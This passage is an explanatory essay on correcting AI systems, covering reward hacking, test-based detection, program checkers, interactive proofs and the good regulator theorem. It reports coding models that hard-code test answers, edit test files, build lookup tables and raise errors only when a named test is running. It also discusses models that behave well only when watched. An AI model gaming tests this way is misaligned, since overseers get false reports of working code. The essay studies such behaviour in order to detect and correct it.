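# Whether AI must understand AI to correct it, and how far machines can correct themselves

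## What correcting an AI system involves

Correcting an AI system means finding something it does wrong and fixing it. For most of the history of computing, programmers did this by reading through the faulty program, finding the lines responsible and rewriting them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the coding agents that now write a good deal of software, have changed the job in two ways. First, nobody wrote such a model line by line, so there are no faulty lines to look for. Second, the corrector (whatever machine finds or repairs the error) is often another model, or the same model reviewing its own work.

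The claim that a machine must understand another AI system before it can correct it has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that no correction is possible without causal knowledge of the system, which means knowing which of its internal states, or which parts of its training, produce the behaviour in question. The weak form is that some errors cannot be corrected without this knowledge.

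A single successful repair by a corrector that knew nothing of the error's causes refutes the strong form, but no number of such repairs can refute the weak form, since the next error might be the exception. The weak form is also hard to establish, because that requires showing that a particular error cannot be removed without causal knowledge, not just that such knowledge helped. The later sections test both forms and examine whether machines correct themselves and one another reliably enough for people to depend on them.

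### How a language model is trained

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training begins with random weights and a huge stock of text from books, web pages and computer code. The model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what came next, then adjusts the weights very slightly to make the right answer more probable. After training on enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly.

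That does not yet make the model useful for practical tasks. Developers usually train it next on examples of the behavior they want (supervised fine-tuning), and then by reward (reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, some procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from another model. In mathematics and programming it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

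Developers can print out any weight in a model, but they can't read what it means. A training algorithm, rather than a person, set the weights by keeping whatever combinations raised the score. Each weight typically affects many unrelated outputs, and each habit typically depends on many weights, so there is no place in the file to look up how the model deals with, say, a failing test. Researchers can recover some of this information, but it takes work.

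Training by reward also has a well-known weakness, because the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment where this definition becomes exact. The model has to write an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, the test is in a second file, and it can edit both. The proxy reward $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the test passes. The true reward $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Reward hacking is then any attempt with $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$, such as one that rewrites the test so that it always passes.

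### Four steps and three kinds of understanding

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of this research, compares correction to medical treatment. A language model (the patient) produces an output. A critic (the doctor) examines it and gives feedback, which may be a score or a written comment. A refiner (the treatment) uses the feedback to produce a better output. The same model may fill all three roles, or the feedback may be external, meaning it comes from a source other than the model's own judgement, such as a test result or a reference work.

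Pan and colleagues add that some refiners correct the model instead of the output. *Output correction* fixes one answer or action and leaves the system as it was, so the same mistake may well recur. *System correction* changes the model itself, usually by further training, so that it stops making that kind of mistake. This is harder for the corrector because, as Pan and colleagues point out, outsiders may be unable to retrain a closed commercial model, and the feedback has to be in a form that a training algorithm can use.

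Correction can be divided into four steps. *Detection* is noticing an error, *diagnosis* is finding its cause, *repair* is removing the error, and *verification* is checking that it is gone. The medical picture merges detection with diagnosis and leaves out verification, which would be the follow-up appointment. A corrector can skip a step and still succeed, as people do when they restart a frozen computer without knowing why it froze. It can also be good at one step and very bad at the next.

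"Understanding" needs the same treatment, because a corrector might have any of three kinds of it:

- *Task knowledge* is knowing what a right answer is, or how to test one. A teacher with an answer key has it, and needs to know nothing about the pupil.
- A *behavioural model* is the ability to predict what a system will do in given conditions. Someone who has noticed that a pupil slips up on long divisions, but not on short ones, has a modest one.
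- *Causal knowledge*, the kind in the strong form of the proposition, concerns what inside the system or in its training produces the behaviour.

### A model that recognises its tests

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function and supplies tests the function must pass. The model's attempts keep failing some of them, and it eventually writes code that checks whether the input is one of the test inputs and, if so, returns the expected answer. The function then passes every test but is useless for any other input.

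Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a document that sets out a model's test results) that the model occasionally returned expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes altered the tests to match its own output. The May 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes an odder case, in which a test required an error message for a valid version number. Claude Opus 4 added code that checks which functions are currently running and raises the error only if that test is among them.

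**Detection.** Task knowledge goes a long way here. The corrector needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct, and some tests that the model has not seen. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The coding agent sees tests that exercise each feature separately. A hidden set of tests combines those features, in ways that the written specification already requires, and the measure of trouble is the gap between the two pass rates:

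$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and had its own "compiler" look them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Anyone could see from these scores that something was wrong, without knowing anything about the agent.

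A gap between visible and hidden test results shows that something is wrong, but a corrector still has to find out what. For a database task, an agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, though it contained no trick. The agent had built each feature separately, and the features could not share information when a query needed several of them at once. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, though they say that the database program was not a deliberate exploit and that deliberate exploits were rare in their data. Much of what they measure looks more like ordinary incompetence that the visible tests were too weak to expose.

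Unseen tests also help only where someone thinks to run them. Anthropic reports that user testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the habit because it was infrequent in normal use and appeared mostly after several failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in the transcripts of the model's training.

**Diagnosis.** If the aim is only to fix the program, diagnosis means reading it and finding the table, which requires knowledge of the program but not of the model that wrote it. If the aim is to stop the model from writing such programs, the corrector has to find out when or why the model writes them.

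A corrector can answer the first of these with a behavioural model, without knowing what goes on inside the system. Anthropic described a model that made several honest attempts and then wrote a special case, particularly when it could not find a complete solution, when tests made conflicting demands, or when unusual inputs were hard to fit into a general scheme. A corrector who can predict this knows where to look. Anthropic suggested watching for long runs of editing and testing on a single file, code comments that mention a specific test, and unexpected changes to test files.

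Anthropic attributed the habit to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Outsiders have to take that on trust for a commercial model, but the Countdown-Code experiment shows how such a habit can be traced under controlled conditions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, and the filter could not remove them because it checked only whether a solution passed. The researchers then trained small open models on this data, followed by reinforcement learning with only the proxy reward.

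Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat. With it, several others did too, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in 96.3% of its attempts. To check that the cheating examples were responsible, the researchers kept the training set at 2,000 examples and varied only the share of cheats. Cheating appeared later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. This is decent causal evidence, and it came from training experiments, without anyone examining the models' weights. It doesn't fully explain the cheating, however, because Llama3.1-8B went through the same training on the same contaminated data and hardly cheated at all.

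**Repair.** Output correction here means replacing the table with the real function, for which task knowledge and programming skill are enough. In the compiler case, the agent had already produced a better program earlier in the same run, a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. A corrector with access to the hidden tests could have picked the genuine compiler without writing any code.

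The ways a corrector can repair the model itself depend on what it understands about the model. If it has a behavioural model, it can change the conditions that trigger the habit, for example by adding an instruction to write general solutions, but this leaves the AI model itself unchanged. If it knows how training caused the habit, it can remove the cheating examples from the data or change the reward. Anthropic changed the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported that the behaviour became much less frequent in typical use, but called its measures partial. The Claude Opus 4 case, in which the model searched for the name of the running test, dates from three months later.

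One reason to want the deeper repair is that the habit of cheating may spread beyond code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises a 2025 finding from Anthropic that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning later misbehaved on unrelated ones. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned cheating strategies from reinforcement learning alone and generalised very little beyond seeking reward where it was fairly easy to get. How far the habit spreads seems to depend on details of the training, and a corrector that looks only at code would not detect misbehaviour elsewhere.

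**Verification.** Rerunning the original tests does not help, since the faulty program passed them. Showing the agent more tests does not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Even a gap of zero would show only that the program handles the finite set of combinations in the hidden tests.

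Checking a repaired model is harder than checking a repaired program, because the corrector has to establish that a rare behavior is gone even on tasks that nobody has set yet. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), methods for evaluating reward hacking remain underdeveloped and often consist of having a language model read and judge an agent's reasoning after the fact. When a repair is checked this way, someone also has to check how well the language model judges.

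### Why the question has become practical

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given in February 2023, Leike (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed a model that writes an entire code base. He said people could not reliably evaluate the result because they are not good at finding subtle bugs. He suggested that a second model could in future point out possible bugs, leaving people the much easier task of confirming each one.

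A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and a four-year deadline. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would research how to improve other AI systems' alignment, the degree to which they pursue what their developers and users intend. The plan called for AI to help evaluate other AI systems, and for automated searches for both "problematic behavior" and "problematic internals". In the terms used here, OpenAI wanted its correctors to have causal knowledge as well as behavioural models. The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) recounts, and whether anyone should hand such research to AI remains in dispute.

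Meanwhile the more modest version became routine. By the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models before late 2025 to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their written reasoning and spot attempted misuse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, told Fortune (2026) that reviewing code became a bottleneck once writing it no longer was, and that Anthropic's solution was a team of Claude instances.

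An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic estimated from past incidents on claude.ai that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. If the company's estimate of its own product is right, the reviewer is a real improvement, since very good engineers had missed these bugs, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

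When neither people nor a reviewing model reads the code closely, only the tests are left to catch errors, and they work less well as programs get bigger. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The fit is loose, and some small tasks went badly while some large ones went well. But the worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

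## Correcting a machine without knowing how it works

A test suite catches only the errors that its inputs trigger. Some tasks allow a better check, which catches any wrong answer with a known probability, whatever machine produced it. Computer scientists have collected such checks since the 1970s. In a few cases, they have also found ways to get right answers from a machine that gives wrong ones, without examining how it works.

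### Checking a product without redoing it

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest of these checks in 1977. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications of single numbers, or a billion for $n = 1000$. Suppose a machine takes the matrices $A$ and $B$ and returns a matrix $C$ that is supposed to be their product. The corrector tosses a coin $n$ times to fill a column $r$ with zeros and ones, and then compares

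$$A(Br) \quad \text{with} \quad Cr.$$

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only $n^2$ multiplications, so the comparison takes about $3n^2$, or three million here, and the corrector never has to compute $AB$.

If $C$ is right, the two sides always agree. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say $d_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Row $i$ of $Dr$ is then $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever those other terms add up to, at most one of the two values $r_j = 0$ and $r_j = 1$ can make the total zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. With 20 fresh columns, that probability is at most $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million, and the check takes about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

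The probability comes from the corrector's coin tosses, not from any assumption about the machine, so the bound holds even if the machine has a systematic fault or someone built it to deceive. But the machine must commit to $C$ before the corrector picks $r$, because a machine given $r$ in advance could easily construct a wrong $C$ that passes.

Freivalds' test is a clear example of how checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Much of the hope for machines correcting machines depends on this general claim, so its limits matter. Even for matrices, the test is faster only than the best *known* methods of multiplication, since nobody has proved that a method almost as fast as the test is impossible. Sometimes checking is harder than producing. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) points out that a proof that a program is right on every input is nearly always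 far more complex than the program.

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the general notion of a program checker. In the version given by Mori and Itoh (1994), in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, a checker for a function $f$ is an efficient randomised program that can call a suspect program $P$ on any inputs it likes. It has to meet two conditions:

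- If $P$ is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 2/3, whichever input $x$ the user cares about.
- If $P(x) \neq f(x)$, the checker reports "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3.

Running the checker repeatedly and taking the majority verdict raises the 2/3 probability as close to 1 as desired. The definition does not specify what the checker reports when $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong on another input. The checker tests one answer at a time, so a user who gets the verdict "correct" learns very little about the program's other answers.

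### Getting right answers out of a faulty program

A checker can reject a wrong answer but cannot supply the right one. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced a way to do so, which they called a self-corrector, in a 1990 paper (journal version 1993). A self-corrector runs the faulty program on other inputs and works out the right answer from the results.

The simplest case is a linear function, one for which $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, on a finite set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. For such a function, $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. The corrector picks $r$ at random and computes

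$$P(x+r) - P(r).$$

Suppose $P$ errs on a fraction $e$ of all inputs. Since $r$ is equally likely to be any input, $P(r)$ is wrong with probability $e$. The sum $x + r$ is also equally likely to be any input, because each value of $x + r$ comes from exactly one $r$, so $P(x+r)$ is wrong with probability $e$ too. The result can be wrong only if at least one of the two calls is wrong, which happens with probability at most $2e$.

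For example, suppose a program $P$ computes $f(x) = 3x$ on the numbers 0 to 9, keeping only the last digit, and its only error is that $P(4) = 7$ when it should be 2. Calling $P(4)$ again doesn't help, because it returns 7 every time. But with $r = 5$, the corrector computes $P(9) - P(5) = 7 - 5 = 2$. Of the ten possible values of $r$, only 0 and 4 give a wrong answer, a fraction of 2/10, which is exactly $2e$ for $e = 1/10$.

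Repetition does the rest. If $e$ is 5%, each trial errs at most 10% of the time, and the trials are independent because the corrector draws a new $r$ for each. A majority of 11 trials is wrong only if six or more of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{11-k} \approx 0.0003.$$

If $P$ errs on 5% of inputs, the corrected program has about a 0.03% chance of error on every input, including those on which $P$ alone is always wrong. The guarantee requires $2e$ to be below one half, so this method may be unable to correct a program that errs on a quarter or more of its inputs.

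This seems to settle the strong form of the proposition, at least for output correction. The corrector uses one equation that $f$ satisfies. It has no information about how $P$ works, where its errors lie or what caused them, and it needn't be able to compute $f$ unaided. But the corrector leaves $P$ as faulty as before, and anyone who calls $P$ directly still gets 7. Mori and Itoh come closer to system correction with what they call a self-debugger, which produces a new program with a smaller share of errors, again only by calling the old one.

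Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester checks whether $e$ is small by picking random pairs of inputs and counting how often $P(x_1 + x_2)$ differs from $P(x_1) + P(x_2)$. A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so a second test compares $P(z+1)$ with $P(z) + f(1)$, which requires the tester to know the right answer for one input. For multiplication with a fixed modulus, Warmbrand gives a tester that passes programs with errors on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails those with errors on at least 1 in 16. The user can make these results as reliable as they want with more computation. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail, but a matching corrector works for error rates up to 1 in 16, so those that pass can still be corrected.

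All this depends heavily on the function. Warmbrand's list of suitable functions includes whole-number multiplication, modular exponentiation and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields. They all have *random self-reducibility*, meaning that the value at any chosen input is easy to compute from the values at random inputs. Many functions lack this property. Mori and Itoh prove that if one-way permutations exist, some functions have a checker but no self-corrector. One-way permutations are scrambling operations that are easy to carry out and hard to undo, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

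Their proof uses a yes-or-no question whose answer is trivially "no" for all but a tiny share of inputs and very hard to find for the rest. Consider a program that answers "no" to all the trivial inputs and "yes" to all the hard ones. It errs on fewer than one input in $2^n$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem, so for $n = 30$ it errs on fewer than one in a billion. Despite this low error rate, no corrector can fix the program, because its answers contain no information about the hard inputs, where the answers matter.

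### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Majority voting as a cure for faults is older than any of this. John von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), wanted to know whether a machine could be more dependable than the parts it consists of. Suppose three copies of a circuit, each wrong with probability $\eta$, feed their outputs to a voting part that itself fails with probability $\varepsilon$. The final output is then wrong with probability

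$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

With $\eta = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this comes to about 1.7%, most of which is now due to the voter. Adding more copies doesn't reduce the voter's errors, and the output can't be more reliable than the last part it passes through.

Von Neumann's solution was to have no last part. In his design each signal travels on a large bundle of wires, and its value is whatever the great majority of them carry. After each operation, a restoring stage takes random sets of three wires and gives each set its own voting part. If 10% of the wires were wrong before this stage, the same formula gives about 3.7% after it, then 1.4%, and the figure settles near 1%. No single voter matters any more, and the bundle as a whole carries a wrong value only if a great many wires fail at once. (The scheme breaks down if the voting parts fail more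 than one time in six, because they then add errors faster than the voting removes them.)

The parts have to fail independently, and three copies of the same faulty program do not. The self-corrector uses only one program, which may well be systematically wrong, and gets its independence from its own random choice of $r$.

### Questioning a stronger machine

Redundancy and self-correction assume that the machine is merely faulty. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, are meant for a machine that may be much more powerful than the corrector and may be trying to fool it. A *prover* claims that an answer is right. A *verifier*, which has limited computing power but can make random choices, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim.

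The prover might claim that two networks of dots and lines differ, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. This can be hard to establish for large networks. To test the claim, the verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is again less than one in a million.

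The verifier in such a protocol may learn almost nothing about the proof. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a protocol, due to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, that would let someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, convince experts that the proof exists. If the person answers every random challenge correctly, the experts become statistically certain of this, but they learn only an upper limit on the proof's length. They then have good grounds for believing the hypothesis without understanding how it was proved.

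Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to trained models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A model's average accuracy does not guarantee that a particular answer is correct, so they train the model to prove each answer it gives to a verifier written by hand. The verifier must satisfy two conditions. *Completeness* means that some honest prover can always get the right answer accepted. *Soundness* means that no prover, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code, can get a wrong answer accepted with more than a small probability $s$.

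The experiment uses a modest task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of integers $a$ and $b$ such that $a x_1 + b x_2 = y$, where $y$ is the claimed divisor. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that $-1 \times 84 + 3 \times 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer never passes these checks, so $s$ is zero.

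Amit and colleagues trained a small language model of 6.3 million weights on this task in several ways:

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training on plain proofs, the model gave a right answer without a valid proof almost 39% of the time. To keep the guarantee, a user has to throw those answers away or ask again, though better training made them much less common. The method also detects errors without repairing them. When the verifier rejects an answer, the user can try the model again or find a better model. Each task also needs its own model and a verifier that somebody has proved sound.

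Training with rewards from a verifier has since spread to full-scale language models, where it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues regard this as an implementation of their method. The reward carries over easily, but the verifier may not be sound. For example, a test suite used as the verifier will accept any program that passes it, even one that only looks up stored results.

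In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a person the role of verifier. They aim for "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the person can decide whether to accept a language model's claim without access to the model's internal state. The person checks details one at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Given an upper limit on how often each check passes a false claim, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that the person ever accepts one. This limit holds however the model answers, and even if the questions depend on its earlier replies.

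The user has to supply the limit for each check. In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule with $J$ requirements contains no conflicts. If there is a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes it with probability at least $1/J$. This bound is valid but weak. If a schedule breaks just one of 100 requirements, it takes about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of noticing, whereas checking all 100 in order is certain to find the problem. Freivalds' test does much better because it relies on structure that a schedule lacks. A random column mixes all the entries together, so one wrong entry shows up in at least half of the possible tests.

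People also make mistakes when they check. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time has only about a 67% chance of completing 20 of them without a mistake, so adding checks catches more false claims but also leads to more true ones being rejected. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme with people. They ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier on two sets of very hard exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. It did reject most of the wrong answers that a model had been instructed to defend. They say a model can serve as the checker in their protocol only if someone can bound how often it passes false claims, whatever strategy is used against it. That would be hard to do for a language model.

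### What the coding model breaks

These results all require an exact specification, so that "wrong" means something definite, and a task with structure that the check can use, such as linearity. The errors also have to be random, or at least bounded, with respect to the check.

The division fault in Intel's Pentium processor shows how easily that last condition fails by accident. The chip divided using a table that was missing five entries. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate at one in nine billion random divisions, and Intel estimated in 1994 that an average user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years. But users don't divide random numbers, and when Pratt divided whole numbers below 100 that had each been reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

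Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware to guard against such errors. The workaround Pratt describes multiplies both numbers by a constant whenever the divisor is at risk, which avoids the missing entries without changing the quotient. It uses the structure of division much as a self-corrector would, but it also relies on knowing which divisors are dangerous. A corrector without that knowledge could multiply both numbers by a random constant instead. By Pratt's account, the dangerous divisors lie in five narrow bands covering about half a percent of the range, so a majority vote over a few tries would nearly always give the right quotient, apart from rounding.

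The coding model that recognises its tests is a harder case, though it often meets the first condition. A C compiler, for example, has a demanding specification, and an existing compiler can supply the right result for any test program. The corrector can therefore detect a lookup table, as long as it follows Freivalds and chooses its tests after the program is finished.

Self-correction doesn't work on a program that stores the answers to its tests, because its error rate $e$ is close to 100% and needs to be below 25%. No amount of voting can turn a table of stored results into a working compiler. Self-correction would also need an equation that gives the correct translation of one program in terms of the translations of random others, and there is no obvious one.

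Mori and Itoh also assume explicitly that the output of $P$ depends only on the current input. The code by Claude Opus 4 that raised an error only inside one test violates this assumption. A tester could call such a function a million times under the test's name and learn nothing about how it behaves in use. To restore the assumption, the corrector has to make its calls look like ordinary use, which requires some idea of what the program checks. So even a corrector that treats the code as a closed box may need a modest model of its behaviour.

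Checking is much harder when the claim is that a model "is aligned", because nobody has written down what developers and users intend as a function $f$ with a right output for every input. Ordinary software testing has a milder version of this difficulty, called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a tool that reliably tells whether a program passed its test "a myth". Testers mistake some faulty behaviour for correct behaviour, and vice versa. With alignment, people can disagree about the right answer even after looking at the output carefully, and intentions change with the situation.

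The word also covers more than outputs. Two models might have behaved identically so far, one because it pursues what its users want and the other because it expects someone to be checking. A verifier that sees only answers can separate them only if it finds a question on which they differ. It has no counterpart of $f(x+r) - f(r)$ to help, since good conduct on a thousand random requests does not determine what good conduct would be on a dangerous one. The lazy program in Mori and Itoh's proof is a fair warning here. (Even for properties with an exact definition, Rice's theorem rules out a general method of deciding from a program's code whether its behaviour has them.)

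Some parts of alignment can still be specified exactly, as cheating is in Countdown-Code. To check whether a model edited a test file, a corrector only has to compare the file before and after. It can enforce rules like this without knowing anything about the model. But someone has to think of each rule first, and a model that leaves the test file alone can still cheat by filling its program with stored answers.

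## Arguments that a corrector must model what it corrects

A corrector can enforce a ban on editing test files without knowing anything about the AI system it corrects. But a corrector that has to deal with whatever goes wrong must choose among many possible repairs, and several theorists have argued that it can't choose well without a model of the system. "Model" here means a representation of something else, as a map represents a country, though the theorists don't all use the word in the same sense. The most famous of their results proves much less than its title suggests.

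### The good regulator theorem

That result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked what a regulator needs to keep a system steady. A *disturbance* upsets the system, the regulator makes a *response*, and the two together produce an *outcome*. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind are among the disturbances, the response takes place in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. For a corrector, the disturbances would be faults in an AI system, the responses would be repairs, and the outcome would be the system's condition afterwards.

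Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure this variation by entropy. If outcome $z$ occurs with probability $p(z)$, the entropy is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which outcome occurred. It is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose three faults are equally likely, the corrector has three repairs, and each combination leaves the system in condition $a$, $b$ or $c$:

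| | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Fault 2 | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| Fault 3 | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |

A corrector that always makes repair 1 produces each outcome a third of the time, so the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it answers fault 1 with repair 1, fault 2 with repair 3 and fault 3 with repair 2, the outcome is always $a$ and the entropy is zero. If it chooses between repairs 1 and 2 with equal probability for fault 1, but still handles the other faults the same way, the outcome is $b$ one time in six and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

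The proof relies on the harm that such coin tosses do. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes makes two different responses to the same state of the system, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the response with the more common outcome makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal. This always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a function $h: S \to R$, which assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind the simplest optimal regulator, and the function makes it a "model" of the system.

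The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it gives little support to the claim that a machine must understand what it corrects. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on mathematical work. One problem is that any function from states to responses counts as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) points out that this includes a function that gives the same response to every state. A corrector that responds to every problem by restoring last week's backup would therefore count as a model of the system, though it has no information about it. So would the self-corrector for linear functions, which applies the same formula whatever errors the program makes.

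Wentworth also objects that the regulator in the proof is given the state of the system directly. In the table, this amounts to telling the corrector which fault has occurred, so the theorem assumes that the detection and diagnosis a real corrector would have to do are already done. The proof also doesn't restrict how the regulator works internally. A list with three entries can implement the function above just as well as a machine that reasons about faults. And because entropy measures only how constant the outcome is, a corrector that always ends in $c$ gets a perfect score even if $c$ means that the system no longer runs.

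Conant and Ashby accept that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. It still defends a version of the claim that regulators need models, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as if it had one. This may be a good way to describe regulators, but it doesn't require the designer of a corrector to build anything extra.

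### When a corrector has to keep a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator some data $X$ instead of the state $S$, which may leave the state uncertain, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Its best response then depends only on the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the data. At this stage the regulator still only has to behave *as if* it had worked out the posterior, because a long enough list matching data to responses would work just as well.

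Wentworth adds a second round of data so that the regulator has to contain the posterior. The regulator receives $X$, stores a summary $M$, and later receives $Y$, which determines the task it faces. It then has to respond using only $M$ and $Y$. He requires $M$ to contain as little information as possible without making any response worse.

For example, suppose a corrector reads a long error log, keeps a short note, and gets its repair job the next day. One log makes fault A 60% likely, and another makes it 80% likely. If the job is always to repair the likelier fault, the note can read "A" in both cases. But if the repair for A is sometimes so expensive that it is worth making only when A is more than 70% likely, the two logs call for different decisions, so they need different notes. If the possible jobs are varied enough, any two different posteriors call for different responses on at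 least one job, so each posterior needs its own note. Since the note must also be as short as possible, logs that give the same posterior get the same note. The notes therefore match the posteriors one to one, which makes them a model in a much more ordinary sense.

This is a real improvement, but the conclusion doesn't apply to a corrector that fails any of the conditions. A corrector with room to store the whole log doesn't need a summary, and one that is good but not optimal can use a rougher summary. The model also covers only what the later jobs depend on. If they depend on what an AI system will do but not on how its weights produce that behaviour, the corrector needs a behavioural model but no causal knowledge.

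Control engineers have a related result for regulators that learn of a disturbance only from the error it causes. Conant and Ashby thought this kind of regulation inferior, because something has to go wrong before the regulator acts. In their example, a cow in icy wind has a centre in its brain that generates more heat if its blood cools, but ordinarily its skin senses the cold first and the cow warms itself before its blood cools. Correctors of AI systems often have to rely on the inferior kind, since they tend to learn of a fault from its effects.

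Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976) tells engineers what such a regulator must contain. Consider a cruise control on a car that reaches a long, even hill. If the controller adds engine force in proportion to the shortfall in speed, $e$, the car settles where the extra force $ke$ balances the pull of the hill, $d$. This leaves a permanent shortfall of

$$e = \frac{d}{k}.$$

If the controller also adds force in proportion to the *accumulated* shortfall, the force keeps rising as long as any shortfall remains, so the car can settle only at $e = 0$.

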